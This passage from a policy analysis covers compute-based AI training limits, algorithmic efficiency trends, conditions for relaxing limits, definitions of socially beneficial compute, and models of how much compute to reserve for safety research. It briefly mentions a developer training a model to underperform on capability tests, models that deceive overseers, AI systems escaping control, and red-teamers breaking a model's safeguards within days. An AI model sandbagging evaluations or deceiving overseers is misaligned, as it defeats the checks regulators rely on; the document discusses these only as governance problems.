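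Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to innovations that save more compute as runs get larger. The biggest was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, which most language models now use. Extending their measurements to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, they estimate that the switch cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Training on more data relative to the number of parameters cut it by a further factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

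If they are right, a training limit would also slow improvements in efficiency. Developers could not get the larger compute savings that existing designs would bring in bigger runs, and they might never discover a design whose advantage appears only above the limit. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm that cuts compute twofold at 10^15 FLOP and a thousandfold at 10^25. Researchers could find the thousandfold saving under the sample pledge's limit but not under MIRI's.

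The evidence for this is thin. The experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, so the result depends on extending a trend across several orders of magnitude. Better data may also explain much of the progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Patel and Han trained small models on every combination of public data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. Researchers can test ways of filtering text in small runs, which a limit would not restrict, although large models may benefit less from filtering.

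Together, the data and design improvements came to 1.57× a year, well below the other estimates. The experiment left out reinforcement learning, the source of many recent gains, and was too small to detect efficiency improvements that appear only at scale. Efficiency would probably rise more slowly under a limit than the current 10× a year, but nobody has measured how much more slowly.

The table shows what different rates would mean if they lasted. The last two columns give the time until a training run at the limit could match Grok 4, assuming the limit began when xAI released that model.

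| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | A 10^24 run after five years equals | 10^24 limit matches Grok 4 after | 10^26 limit matches Grok 4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | Dwarkesh Podcast, small pretraining runs | 9.5 × 10^24 | 14 years | 3.6 years |
| 3× | 2024 paper, pretraining | 2.4 × 10^26 | 5.7 years | 18 months |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 7.8 × 10^27 | 3.5 years | 11 months |
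| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^29 | 2.7 years | 8 months |
| 20× | MIRI, catching up | 3.2 × 10^30 | 2.1 years | 6 months |

At 10× a year, a country that adopted the sample limit at the end of 2026 would allow models stronger than Grok 4 from the first day. The real gap was even shorter because some developers use compute better than others. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 performed similarly with roughly 10^26 FLOP of training compute, about a fifth as much.

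Rising efficiency also changes who can build a given model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes an access effect, in which more people can afford a given capability, from a performance effect, in which everyone gets more from the same budget. Normally the biggest spenders stay ahead and can use their stronger models for defence, such as detecting cyberattacks by people with weaker ones. Under a training limit, the leaders could no longer pull ahead by spending more on a run, while smaller developers would keep approaching the limit, so the defensive lead would shrink the longer the limit lasted.

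### Other routes to capability

A developer who has reached the limit can let the finished model think for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this extra inference could make up for a great deal of missing training. It works best on tasks that the model can already solve at least sometimes. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that extra inference often beats extra reinforcement learning on such tasks. But more training can enable a model to solve tasks that it couldn't solve with any amount of inference.

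Inference also costs money each time a model is used, so it is a poor substitute for training in a chatbot with millions of users. It is more practical for a few valuable or dangerous jobs, such as designing a drug or planning a cyberattack. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warns that substituting inference for training lets more companies compete near the frontier, so regulators can no longer rely on watching the few firms with the largest training runs. He suggests that they also monitor inference compute, data and new algorithms.

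Distillation also lets developers stay under the limit without giving up much ability. Epoch AI notes, however, that it makes existing capabilities cheaper but does not by itself take developers beyond the best model they have trained. If the whole world kept the limit, the supply of stronger models to distill from would stop growing. A limit in one country alone would not have this effect, because its companies could learn from larger models trained abroad.

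AI systems that do AI research could matter more than either. Economists describe the returns to research with a number, r. Doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If AI can replace the researchers and r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, even with a fixed stock of chips. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Most ignore the possibility that efficiency depends on larger runs, which would make an acceleration less likely. But many also assume the old 3× rate, which leads them to understate the chance of an acceleration.

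Epoch AI's author thinks a runaway acceleration is unlikely but gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold rise in efficiency within a year. A training run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP could then achieve what takes 10^29 FLOP today. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that progress could be slower because millions of virtual researchers may struggle to divide up their work and recombine it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow the acceleration without preventing it. The prospect of AI doing the research is the main reason not to rely on a training limit alone, because a limit set for the pace of human researchers could fail within months.

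### Keeping the limit tight

Regulators could lower the limit as efficiency rises, but they would eventually have to police very small clusters. At 10× a year, the sample limit would have to fall from 10^26 to 10^21 FLOP in five years to hold capabilities steady, and a single H100 can perform 10^21 operations in a month. Well before then, the limit would forbid ordinary university research and inspectors would lose track of the machines. Even at the slower rate of 3×, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that a model needing 10,000 H100s would need only about 1,000 two years later. A schedule written in advance would also almost certainly use the wrong rate. An agency that measured the gain each year could correct the rate, but the clusters it had to police would still become very small.

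A second remedy is to slow the gain itself by restricting research. *Article VIII* of the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers any improvement in the methods for creating frontier models that makes them more capable or more efficient to develop or use. It also covers training spread across consumer hardware, alternatives to machine learning, and better AI chips. An international body would classify each activity as either banned or controlled, meaning monitored. Countries could not fund, teach or publish banned research, and the body could revise the categories as the field changed.

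This would address the cause of the problem, but inspectors would have to police ideas. A useful experiment may need only a few chips, and a person can carry the result across a border in their head. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that checking would become even harder if AI systems able to do the research were widely available. It is also legally unsettled whether such secrecy violates free speech. In 1979 the American government tried to stop a magazine from publishing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the question. The wording could also restrict work that the reserved share is meant to support, such as a hospital's effort to make a diagnostic model cheaper to run.

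A government could instead limit what models can do, for example by capping their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and GPT-6 Astra led with 166 in September 2026. At that rate, a cap of 170 would have been about three and a half months away. The cap would cover gains from better data, distillation and clever training, however few FLOP they used. But a model can't be scored until it exists, which is MIRI's reason for limiting compute instead. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks examiners could often catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and by having AI auditors search the developer's records. A capability cap would work better as a second check on models below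 the training limit than as a replacement for that limit.

The same group proposes that developers doing AI research with AI be allowed to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The delay would have little effect while AI progress was slow, but a large effect if it became very fast. The public would also usually get a new model before its developer could use it to build the next one, giving outsiders time to find its faults. But the rule would not cap the capabilities of the models used, since every model eventually becomes old enough to use. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as AI research. An engineer who asks a new model to fix a data-processing script may be doing routine maintenance or preparing the next training run. Even so, the rule complements a training limit particularly well, because it slows a kind of progress that the limit largely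 doesn't affect.

The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term system would regulate risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would cap it. The group's illustrative cap is about 1% per company per month. Three companies at that level would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group chose its figure for a race with China, where it assumes that going at full speed would carry a 75% risk.

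A risk ceiling would reward a company for using a safer design, which a FLOP count cannot do. But nobody can check the risk estimates against experience, because the event they describe would happen only once. Companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a firm it disliked. A FLOP count is a cruder measure of danger, but outsiders can dispute it with evidence.

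### Revising or lifting the limit

Most proposals say much more about imposing a limit than about ending one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks for a relaxation condition, an event that would allow a compute limit signed by the NATO countries and China to rise. In descending order of importance, he wants the condition to track the real danger accurately, leave countries some freedom to change course, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties.

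| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
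| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, comes closest to the purpose of the limit, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for a combined 3,000 hours, and none of them got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the limit too early. An absence of incidents is easier to observe, but it is weak evidence about stronger models that nobody has been allowed to build. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose.

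Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to work out the conditions during that time. The conditions would have to cover AI systems escaping control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. He includes withdrawal mainly in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, and would leave it out if there were no such country.

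Five years is a long time at current rates of progress. Finke himself says a compute limit will not pause AI development. If the limit weakened 10× a year, it would be 100,000 times weaker by the time the parties voted on how to relax it, so they would need the power to lower it before then. The end date also favours any party that wants the limit gone, because such a party could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to expire.

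A national pledge could reverse that default with a clause like this invented one:

> *Review.* Each year the agency will publish its estimate of how much algorithmic efficiency has improved and may lower the limit in response. Within five years an independent body will propose conditions for raising the limit. The limit will stay in force until the legislature adopts such conditions and the body confirms that developers have met them.

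This default could leave a country stuck with an outdated limit if the independent body never agreed on any conditions. The legislature could still repeal the pledge, but it would have to do so openly.

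## What would count as a socially beneficial purpose?

The sample pledge lists five beneficial purposes: AI safety research, defence against cyberattacks and epidemics, public health, clean energy, and education. A company that must give up chip-hours will want its existing work to count as one of these, and a government that wants to meet its target cheaply may be willing to agree. The definition therefore has to work even when people try to stretch it.

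Drafters have four main options. They could write a closed list into the agreement, refer to aims that governments already share, let each country file its own list for others to review, or have an independent panel judge each project. Three invented projects show how the options differ:

- *Drug discovery.* A pharmaceutical company trains a model to propose new drug molecules. It keeps the model secret and will patent whatever it finds, which could be a treatment for tuberculosis or for baldness.
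- *Safety research that also improves capability.* An AI company trains a second model to check the reasoning of its main model, hoping to catch deception. The checker also catches ordinary mistakes, so the company can use it to train a stronger main model.
- *Public chatbot.* A ministry runs a cheap chatbot that answers questions about taxes, benefits and schools. It uses an existing model, so nearly all of its compute goes to inference.

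### Four definitions

With a closed list, the negotiators decide once which purposes count, and changing the list means amending the agreement. Companies can plan for what the list allows, but they can also interpret its categories too broadly. The drug company would claim a public health purpose, and an inspector would have little basis for refusing even if the drug treated baldness. The checking model passes, however much capability it adds, because the list includes safety research. The chatbot fails unless the ministry adds some homework help and calls it an education service.

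The obvious set of shared aims is the UN Sustainable Development Goals, which all UN members adopted in 2015. The 17 goals have 169 targets, mostly for 2030. Using them would let negotiators avoid an argument about values, but somebody would still have to decide whether a project serves a goal, and the goals can't change until the UN replaces them. They are also very broad; Goal 8, for example, includes economic growth, so a company could claim that almost any profitable AI service advances it.

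AI can also help and harm the same target. *Good AI for Good* (Theodorou, Nieves and Dignum, 2022) cites an earlier expert study, which found that AI could help achieve 134 of the 169 targets and hinder 59, so at least 24 must be in both groups. A pledge based on the goals would need a way to weigh a project's benefits against its harms.

Drug discovery fits Goal 3, on health. One of its targets is to support research on medicines for diseases that mainly affect developing countries, so a tuberculosis drug would pass even a strict reading. The chatbot fits Goal 16, which covers effective institutions and public access to information. The checking model doesn't clearly fit any goal, because none concerns AI safety. Its developer could cite Goal 9, on industry and innovation, but so could a developer doing pure capability research.

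Country lists would work like national climate plans. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own climate target and files a new plan every five years. Experts review what countries report, but nobody can reject a plan. The sample pledge takes a similar approach but adds a test for each purpose, which gives reviewers a more specific standard to argue about. A government can update its list quickly, but it can also write the list to fit what its ministries and companies already do. Most governments would include their own services, so the chatbot would pass nearly everywhere. Drug discovery would pass wherever the drug industry had influence. Whether the checking model passed would depend on whether the country took the risks of frontier AI seriously.

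An independent panel could judge a project by more than its label and attach conditions. It might accept the drug model if the company promised affordable prices, the checking model if the company published it, and the chatbot if people used it and had no good alternative. The panel would adapt to each case and build up precedents. But applicants would learn which phrases the panel liked, and the people best able to judge AI research often work for the companies that do it, or hope to.

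A panel would also have many applications to review. If the average project used 100,000 of the Republic's 1.3 billion reserved chip-hours, the panel would receive 13,000 applications a year. If it reviewed only projects above 10 million chip-hours, it would receive at most about 130, but a company could split its work into smaller projects to avoid review.

| Project | Closed list | UN goals | Country's own list | Panel |
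|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | Yes, as public health | Yes; on a strict reading, only for some diseases | Yes, if the country lists it | Yes, with conditions on price or access |
| Safety research that improves capability | Yes, by name | Doubtful | Depends on the country | Yes, if published |
| Public chatbot | No, unless relabelled as education | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes, if people use it and lack a good alternative |

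If the reserved share is meant to reduce the dangers of frontier AI, the UN goals should not be the only definition, because they could exclude the research that matters most for that purpose. A mixture would probably work better than any single definition. The agreement could set a short core list, with a minimum amount for safety research, and leave the rest to national lists. A panel could handle only large or disputed projects.

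### Why safety research is the hardest category

Safety research often helps make the next frontier model stronger, while a tax chatbot does little to help. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and the company doing the research will understand that mix much better than a regulator can.

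Mistakes about what counts as safety research also do more harm. An inspector who wrongly accepts a baldness drug as public health diverts some chips to a less deserving use, but one who wrongly accepts capability research as safety research lets the reserved share help produce the efficiency gains that weaken the training limit.

Gan tried to quantify this difficulty with an economic model in which a regulator must fix how a company divides its compute before knowing how safety research works. In the model, the regulator's ignorance adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe in the main comparison when safety work does not advance capability, but it can add 5.9 points when safety work does. Learning in advance whether safety work advances capability would eliminate the 5.9-point increase, while learning whether safety research is productive would not reduce it.

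If safety work also speeds up capability, moving compute into it delays new models less than the regulator expected. The loss arises because the regulator could have ordered more safety research for the same delay but did not. The figures come from an assumed scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so they are not forecasts. They do suggest that a regulator with limited staff should find out how much capability the safety work produces before trying to grade its quality.

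### Publishing the research

The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the research they do with the reserved compute, so that regulators need not separate safety research from capability research in any detail. A company that used the compute for capability research would pay for all the chips and then have to share the findings with its competitors, so it would gain no private advantage and have little reason to cheat. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

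The group would introduce the rule gradually, starting with about 5% of each company's compute, which is little enough to tolerate even if all of it went to capability research. Companies would publish all results and nearly all code, with exceptions approved in advance for things such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure companies published any capability gains. Once the system was producing safety progress without much capability progress, the minimum could rise to about 25%.

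This would make some of the research less useful. A company won't want to reveal its best algorithms, so its researchers may leave them out of experiments that it has to publish. They might test the checking model on an older system and learn little about whether it would catch deception in the newest one. Allowing more redactions makes realistic experiments easier but also restores some of the company's private advantage. The AI Futures Project is unsure how much redaction to allow, which is one reason it wants the government and companies to run a pilot.

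Publication also poses a problem for a country with a training limit, because it removes the private advantage but leaves the capability gain. If the checking model made training twice as efficient, publishing the method would let every developer, including those in countries that had not joined, get twice as much from a run below the limit. The AI Futures Project favours publishing all AI research under an international agreement, but for an American rule it asks that only safety research be published, partly because of what rivals abroad could learn. Some safety research is also dangerous to publish, such as a new way to defeat a model's safeguards, so the exceptions would have to cover more than trade secrets.

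The group also sees the use of auditors as a serious alternative. Auditors would confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The government would then adjust the required minimum to allow for those gains. This would allow realistic experiments in private, but auditors would have to make the judgement that publication avoids and sort workloads in company records. A pledge could rely on publication for general research and on auditors for tests that make sense only on an unreleased frontier model.

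### Eligibility rules for digital public goods

Drafters looking for more concrete rules can borrow from work on digital public goods. Digital public goods are open software, data, content and AI systems that support the UN Sustainable Development Goals and meet certain safeguards. Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT started the Digital Public Goods Alliance in 2019 to define and register them.

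*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines the nine requirements of the Alliance's standard for the United Nations University and the Asian Development Bank. An applicant must show that the product is relevant to the UN goals, release it under an open licence and make its ownership clear. The product must not depend on closed components that users can't replace, and users must be able to extract non-personal data from it. The applicant must also document the product, comply with privacy and other laws, follow open standards, and design it to do no harm.

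AI systems face additional rules, which Mirón Torres (2025), in *AI systems as digital public goods*, sets out on the Alliance's behalf:

- *Data.* The developer releases all the data used to train, validate and test the system.
- *Code and model.* The developer releases the code, the model's architecture and its parameters on open terms.
- *Documentation.* The developer describes the system's intended uses, performance and known weaknesses, and explains where the data came from and how the developer processed it.
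- *Harm.* The developer explains how it considered risks such as bias, poor security and misuse, and what it did about any harm it found.

The secret drug model would clearly fail, and if it had been trained on confidential patient records, it would fail even if the company gave it away. The ministry's chatbot would fail if it ran on one of Meta's Llama models, whose licence sets naming conditions and requires very large platforms to request separate permission. The checking model could pass if its developer released everything, including the training data, and made a case that it served one of the UN goals.

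Very few AI systems have met the standard. In July 2026, the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* listed three among its 243 goods. Stinckwich and colleagues think the rules may be too strict for many useful systems. They would describe openness by degrees and allow controlled access to sensitive data through bodies such as data trusts. Replying for the Alliance in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) say that a system either qualifies or does not. They acknowledge that this excludes some useful systems that rely on sensitive data, but think a looser rule would undermine the standard's other requirements. The Alliance is reviewing the open-data rule, a year after adopting it.

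The full standard would be far too narrow for a reserved share. A hospital's diagnostic model may be very useful because it learned from records that nobody should publish. The standard is also used to certify finished products, whereas a pledge requires classifying chip-hours, including those spent on research that fails. But parts of the standard would be useful here. Every large project could file the documentation and the account of possible harms, and approval could expire after a year, as it does on the Alliance's register. A project that met the whole standard could qualify automatically.

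Openness also doesn't show that a system benefits anyone. Stinckwich and colleagues warn that systems may get the public-good label before anyone has evidence that they are safe, suit local needs or will last. They propose a short set of indicators of social value, economic value, risk and long-term upkeep, and they want funders to ask for evidence again after a system is in use. For the ministry's chatbot, that could mean reporting how many people used it, how often its answers were wrong, and how its cost compared with that of a telephone line.

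### What lower-income countries ask for

The same study offers some evidence of what people in low- and middle-income countries want from public AI. It draws on interviews with 21 experts and a survey of 37, which reflect individual views rather than governments' negotiating positions. Respondents in countries less prepared for AI cared more about systems being free of charge. Interviewees from developing countries also asked for models that work in local languages and for help learning to use them. One government interviewee considered AI without Khmer useless to Cambodians. Another policymaker worried about Pacific languages that have only a few thousand speakers and almost no commercial value.

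Stinckwich and colleagues also recommend shared computing that developing countries can use to adapt and run models. An open model is of little use to a ministry that can't afford the chips to run it, so the definition of beneficial purposes should include inference for public services as well as research. Collecting and labelling text in a language with few speakers takes money and people more than chips, so it belongs under the part of the pledge that reserves research money. A rich country could also count chip-hours that it gives to users abroad.

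Open public software reaches poorer countries. A pilot study by the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026) found 244 deployments of 18 software products in 103 countries, about three-quarters of them in low- and lower-middle-income countries. None of this was research on AI systems, and nearly 40% of the deployments were still in a pilot or implementation phase. The Alliance cautions that the number of deployments is a poor guide to their effects. Kazakhstan, which joined in November 2026, plans to test ways of developing and sharing AI public goods with the United Nations University and the Asian Development Bank.

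### How much freedom should countries have?

Countries want different things from AI, and a pledge that ignored this would attract fewer signatures. The Centre for Future Generations contrasted France's desire to invest heavily in AI for economic growth with the disclosure rules that the United States and China were introducing for developers. Even similar countries emphasise different aims. Theodorou and colleagues searched national AI strategies for words connected with the UN goals and found links to 15 goals in Denmark's and nine in Sweden's. Only Denmark's referred directly to water and clean energy. Word counts are a crude measure of priorities, but they suggest that a single detailed list of purposes would suit few countries well.

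A country with no frontier AI developer may reasonably prefer to fund crop forecasting over safety research. If the agreement forced it to choose from a list written by the US or the EU, it might refuse to sign, or sign and then fund poor projects to fill the quota.

The case against flexibility is that governments can relabel what they already do. If hospitals, schools and universities in the Republic already use 12% of its chip-hours, the government could file a list covering them all and need only another 3% to reach its 15% target. It would announce 1.3 billion chip-hours for the public good, of which about 260 million would be new. With a slightly longer list, it could meet the target without changing anything. Earlier pledges have had trouble with relabelling too.

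A compromise would let countries choose the purposes but not the evidence they must provide. The Republic could put crop forecasting on its list if it also filed a baseline, a test that outsiders could apply and yearly results. Other countries could question the test before any chip-hours counted toward the pledge. This would make relabelling much easier to detect, though it would not prevent it.

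### Additionality

Additionality is the question of whether a pledge produces anything that would not have happened without it. The term is familiar from carbon offsets, where someone who pays to protect a forest wants to know whether the owner was going to cut it down. For the reserved share:

additional use = beneficial use under the pledge − beneficial use that would have happened anyway

An assessor has to estimate the last term because nobody can observe it. The simplest way is to compare each year's chip-hours for beneficial uses with those in the year before the pledge, but AI computing is growing so fast that hospitals, for example, would probably use more every year regardless. Comparing shares avoids some of this problem. If beneficial uses rise from 12% to 15% of all chip-hours, the pledge may have caused the increase. A government could still exaggerate the increase by defining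 beneficial purposes more broadly after the pledge than before it, so it should use the same definitions for both periods.

A good baseline can make the judgement much easier. The Alliance gives the example of ClimWeb, free software that national weather services use to publish forecasts and warnings. Before it was introduced in Africa, more than half of the continent's weather services had never issued a standardised public warning. Services using it have issued more than 3,600 since 2022, so it is reasonable to credit the programme with much of the increase, though few AI projects start from such a low baseline.

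An assessor can also ask whether each project would have happened anyway, which changes the verdicts on the three test cases. The drug model may save lives, but the company would have trained it anyway if it expected to make a profit. The chatbot adds something if the ministry could not otherwise have paid for it, and much less if it replaces a similar service from a private supplier. The checking model is the hardest to assess, because companies already do some safety research and keep poor records of how much. Gan notes that Anthropic's estimate that its safety work uses about 6% of its research compute relies on best-effort labels from a single week.

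Additional chip-hours for a listed purpose can come at the expense of other useful work. If a university moves its chips from physics, which is not on the list, to clean energy, which is, the reported total rises, but the country may be no better off. Counting only new chip-hours would also be unfair to a country that already devoted 15% of its compute to good causes, which would have to do more than a country that had done nothing.

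How much it matters whether the reserved share supports new work depends on what the share is for. If the aim is to produce new safety research quickly, relabelling existing work contributes nothing. If the aim is to stop commercial demand from crowding out hospitals and universities, protecting the chips they already use is valuable even if the total doesn't rise in the first year. The yearly report should therefore give both the total for each purpose and the increase over the baseline, and the government should claim credit for new work only on the increase.

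## How large would the reserved share be, and who would supply it?

The sample pledge reserves 15% of the chip-hours that the Republic's AI data centres deliver and 10% of its spending on AI research. Either figure could be generous or trivial, depending on what counts towards the total, so a percentage pledge is definite only if it defines that total.

### A share of what?

A hypothetical smaller country has 100,000 H100-equivalents. These chips are busy 70% of the time, and companies will install another 30,000 next year. The government spends $200 million a year on AI research, and companies spend $1 billion. An hour on an H100 costs $2. With these invented figures, a 10% share could mean any of the following.

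| Base | 10% of it | Same amount in chips running all year |
|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | 10,000 chips | 10,000 |
| Chip-hours used | 61 million chip-hours | 7,000 |
| Private research spending | $100 million | 5,700, if all of it rents chips |
| New capacity | 3,000 chips | 3,000 |
| Public research budget | $20 million | 1,100, if all of it rents chips |

The largest of these is about nine times the smallest, and a minister could describe any of them as a tenth of the country's AI effort.

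Installed chips are the easiest base to check because an inspector can count them. Chip-hours used are closer to what the pledge is meant to redirect, but counting them requires usage records, and owners would contribute nothing for idle chips. A share of new capacity would be the easiest to get political support for because nobody has to give up a chip already in use, but the reserve would start small. If the country's compute doubled every year, 10% of new capacity would amount to 5% of the total after one year and 7.5% after two.

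Money can pay for things that chips cannot, such as salaries. Basing the share on money also covers a company whose researchers work in the country but whose chips are abroad. But companies have a lot of freedom to decide what to call research.

The value of the reserved hours also depends on where the chips are and when they are available. Ten thousand chips in one building can train a large model, while the same number scattered over fifty sites are mostly useful for inference and small experiments. A ministry's chatbot needs chips at midday, when paying customers want them too. Owners will offer the hours they can't sell if the pledge specifies only a total number of hours.

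The training limit also has to apply to the reserved compute. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. A single run on them would reach the sample limit of 10^26 FLOP in under ten months. If the pledge exempted beneficial projects, a developer could add some medical data to a general-purpose model and train it past the limit as a public health project. Clause 1 of the sample pledge avoids this by covering every person, company and public body, whatever the purpose of the run.

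### Proposed percentages

Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed the largest share for research. Gan reports that they called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. "Ethical use" is a broad phrase, so a company could probably spend much of its third without researching whether its models are safe.

The AI Futures Project gives more detailed reasons for its minimums of 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for published safety research. Serving customers brings in revenue that keeps the business going while research slows. The group included the 25% minimum because some safety research needs a lot of compute, either for experiments or for monitoring models while they run. Either minimum could slow frontier AI development by itself if the government set it high enough, and a customer minimum of 100% would amount to a pause. The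 group chose a combination to balance feasibility against safety.

The customer minimum needs supporting rules because developers could still turn customer use into training data. An outside firm could buy inference, use it to generate training data and sell the data back to the developer. The developer could also train on logs of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from external use. Even then, a company could stockpile training data before the rule took effect.

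The safety minimum would start at about 5%, and the group suggests 5% to 20% for pilots. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, which is at the top of that range.

Bengio's third is a share of research budgets, whereas the AI Futures Project's 25% is a share of all the compute a company has. If a company divides its money and compute in the same proportions, and half of its compute goes to research and development, a third of that is 17% of its total compute. If research and development takes 73%, a third is 24%, almost the same as the AI Futures Project's figure.

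The sample pledge requires less. Its 15% covers five purposes, so a country that divided it evenly would use 3% of its compute for safety research. This may be reasonable for a country whose data centres mainly serve banks and shops, but it is low for a country with frontier developers. There, a separate minimum for those companies would do more for safety than a higher national percentage.

### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

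A company that must give more chips to safety research can take them from serving customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two options in a model of a single AI company that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. In the model, a company that keeps those shares takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work, and has a 75% chance of losing control of AI during that time.

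The model writes the danger at any moment as

danger per month = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) and k(F) are the monthly risk and the step risk at capability F, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves all later danger. Half of the usual learning continues with no dedicated compute, for example from studying models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of the safety share:

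rate of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Taking compute from customers reduces their service now but does not delay any new model. Taking it from research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each dangerous step, and per unit of compute moved, this cuts the total danger by 25% more than taking it from customers does. But it also delays the point at which the company no longer needs capability research and can give that compute to customers. Each percentage point taken from research adds 0.11 months, or about three days, to that delay.

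Whether it is better to take the safety compute from customers or from research depends on how much compute customers could use once the research is over. The break-even point is 63.5% of the company's total. If customers could use everything except the 5% for safety, they would have 95%, so they would lose a lot from a delay in the research and should supply the safety compute. If they could use no more than their original 45%, they would lose little from a delay, and research should contribute the compute.

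In the main case, Gan limits the loss to customers to 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received during the 18 months. Giving safety research a constant 14.8% of compute, all taken from customers, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Spending more of the safety compute early reduces it to 51% for the same loss of service. That schedule starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and falls to 5% halfway to the final capability level. A much simpler schedule, which switches once from 26% to 5%, reduces the chance to 52%.

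Early spending does better because knowledge gained at the start reduces the risk from everything that follows. The AI Futures Project would instead start with a low share, because governments and companies have to learn how to run the scheme. The two approaches are compatible if the pilots take place before the dangerous period begins. In this model, a government that waited until that period to start at 5% would spend too little in the months when spending helps most.

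Few of the model's inputs are measured. The 75%, the 18 months and the judgement behind the value of safety research come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40%. The model therefore can't be used to show that safety research works, because that is one of its assumptions. Gan also assumes the starting shares, the square roots and the even split between the two kinds of risk, and assumes that all danger ends when the process finishes. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is set at 25%, the early schedule lowers it to 14%, and the 63.5% threshold stays the same.

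The advice on whether to take the reserved compute from research or from customers is more sensitive to assumptions. If capability research takes more than 64% of a company's compute, taking the share from research sacrifices less value, however much customers could use later. Real companies fall both above and below that threshold. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and half in 2025. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, though this includes free users and internal use. The advice also depends on how quickly the value that customers place on extra service levels off. The share should come from research if that value levels off faster than a square root, and from customers if it levels off more slowly.

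A training limit favours taking the reserved compute from research. Gan requires the company to reach the final capability level with no more than 12 months' delay, and much of the case for sparing research depends on reaching that level soon. A country that adopts a training limit has chosen to delay reaching it. Capability research also makes the limit less effective over time. The pledge could therefore bar developers from meeting their reserved share by cutting service to outside customers.

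### Ways to obtain the compute

A government can buy the reserved compute, encourage companies to supply it or order them to. The main options divide the cost differently.

| Instrument | Who pays | Does it guarantee compute? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data centre | Taxpayers | Yes, once it is running | Slow, and leaves private chips where they are |
| Renting private capacity | Taxpayers | While the budget lasts | Can raise prices for everyone else |
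| Condition on tax relief | Taxpayers, through lost revenue | Only from companies that want the relief | Companies choose the cheapest way to comply |
| Levy | Data centre owners and their customers | No, it raises money | Owners can build elsewhere |
| Tradable obligation | Companies | Yes, for the country as a whole | Needs reliable records of every project |
| Direct mandate | Companies | Yes, if enforced | Legal challenges |

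*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) values an H100 at $30,000. At that price, 10,000 of them for a public data centre would cost $300 million, not including the building or electricity. To own a tenth of the total, the government would need about 11,100, because its purchases would add to that total. Renting 10,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $175 million. Renting costs more over several years, but it lets a government start within weeks and rent newer chips as they come out.

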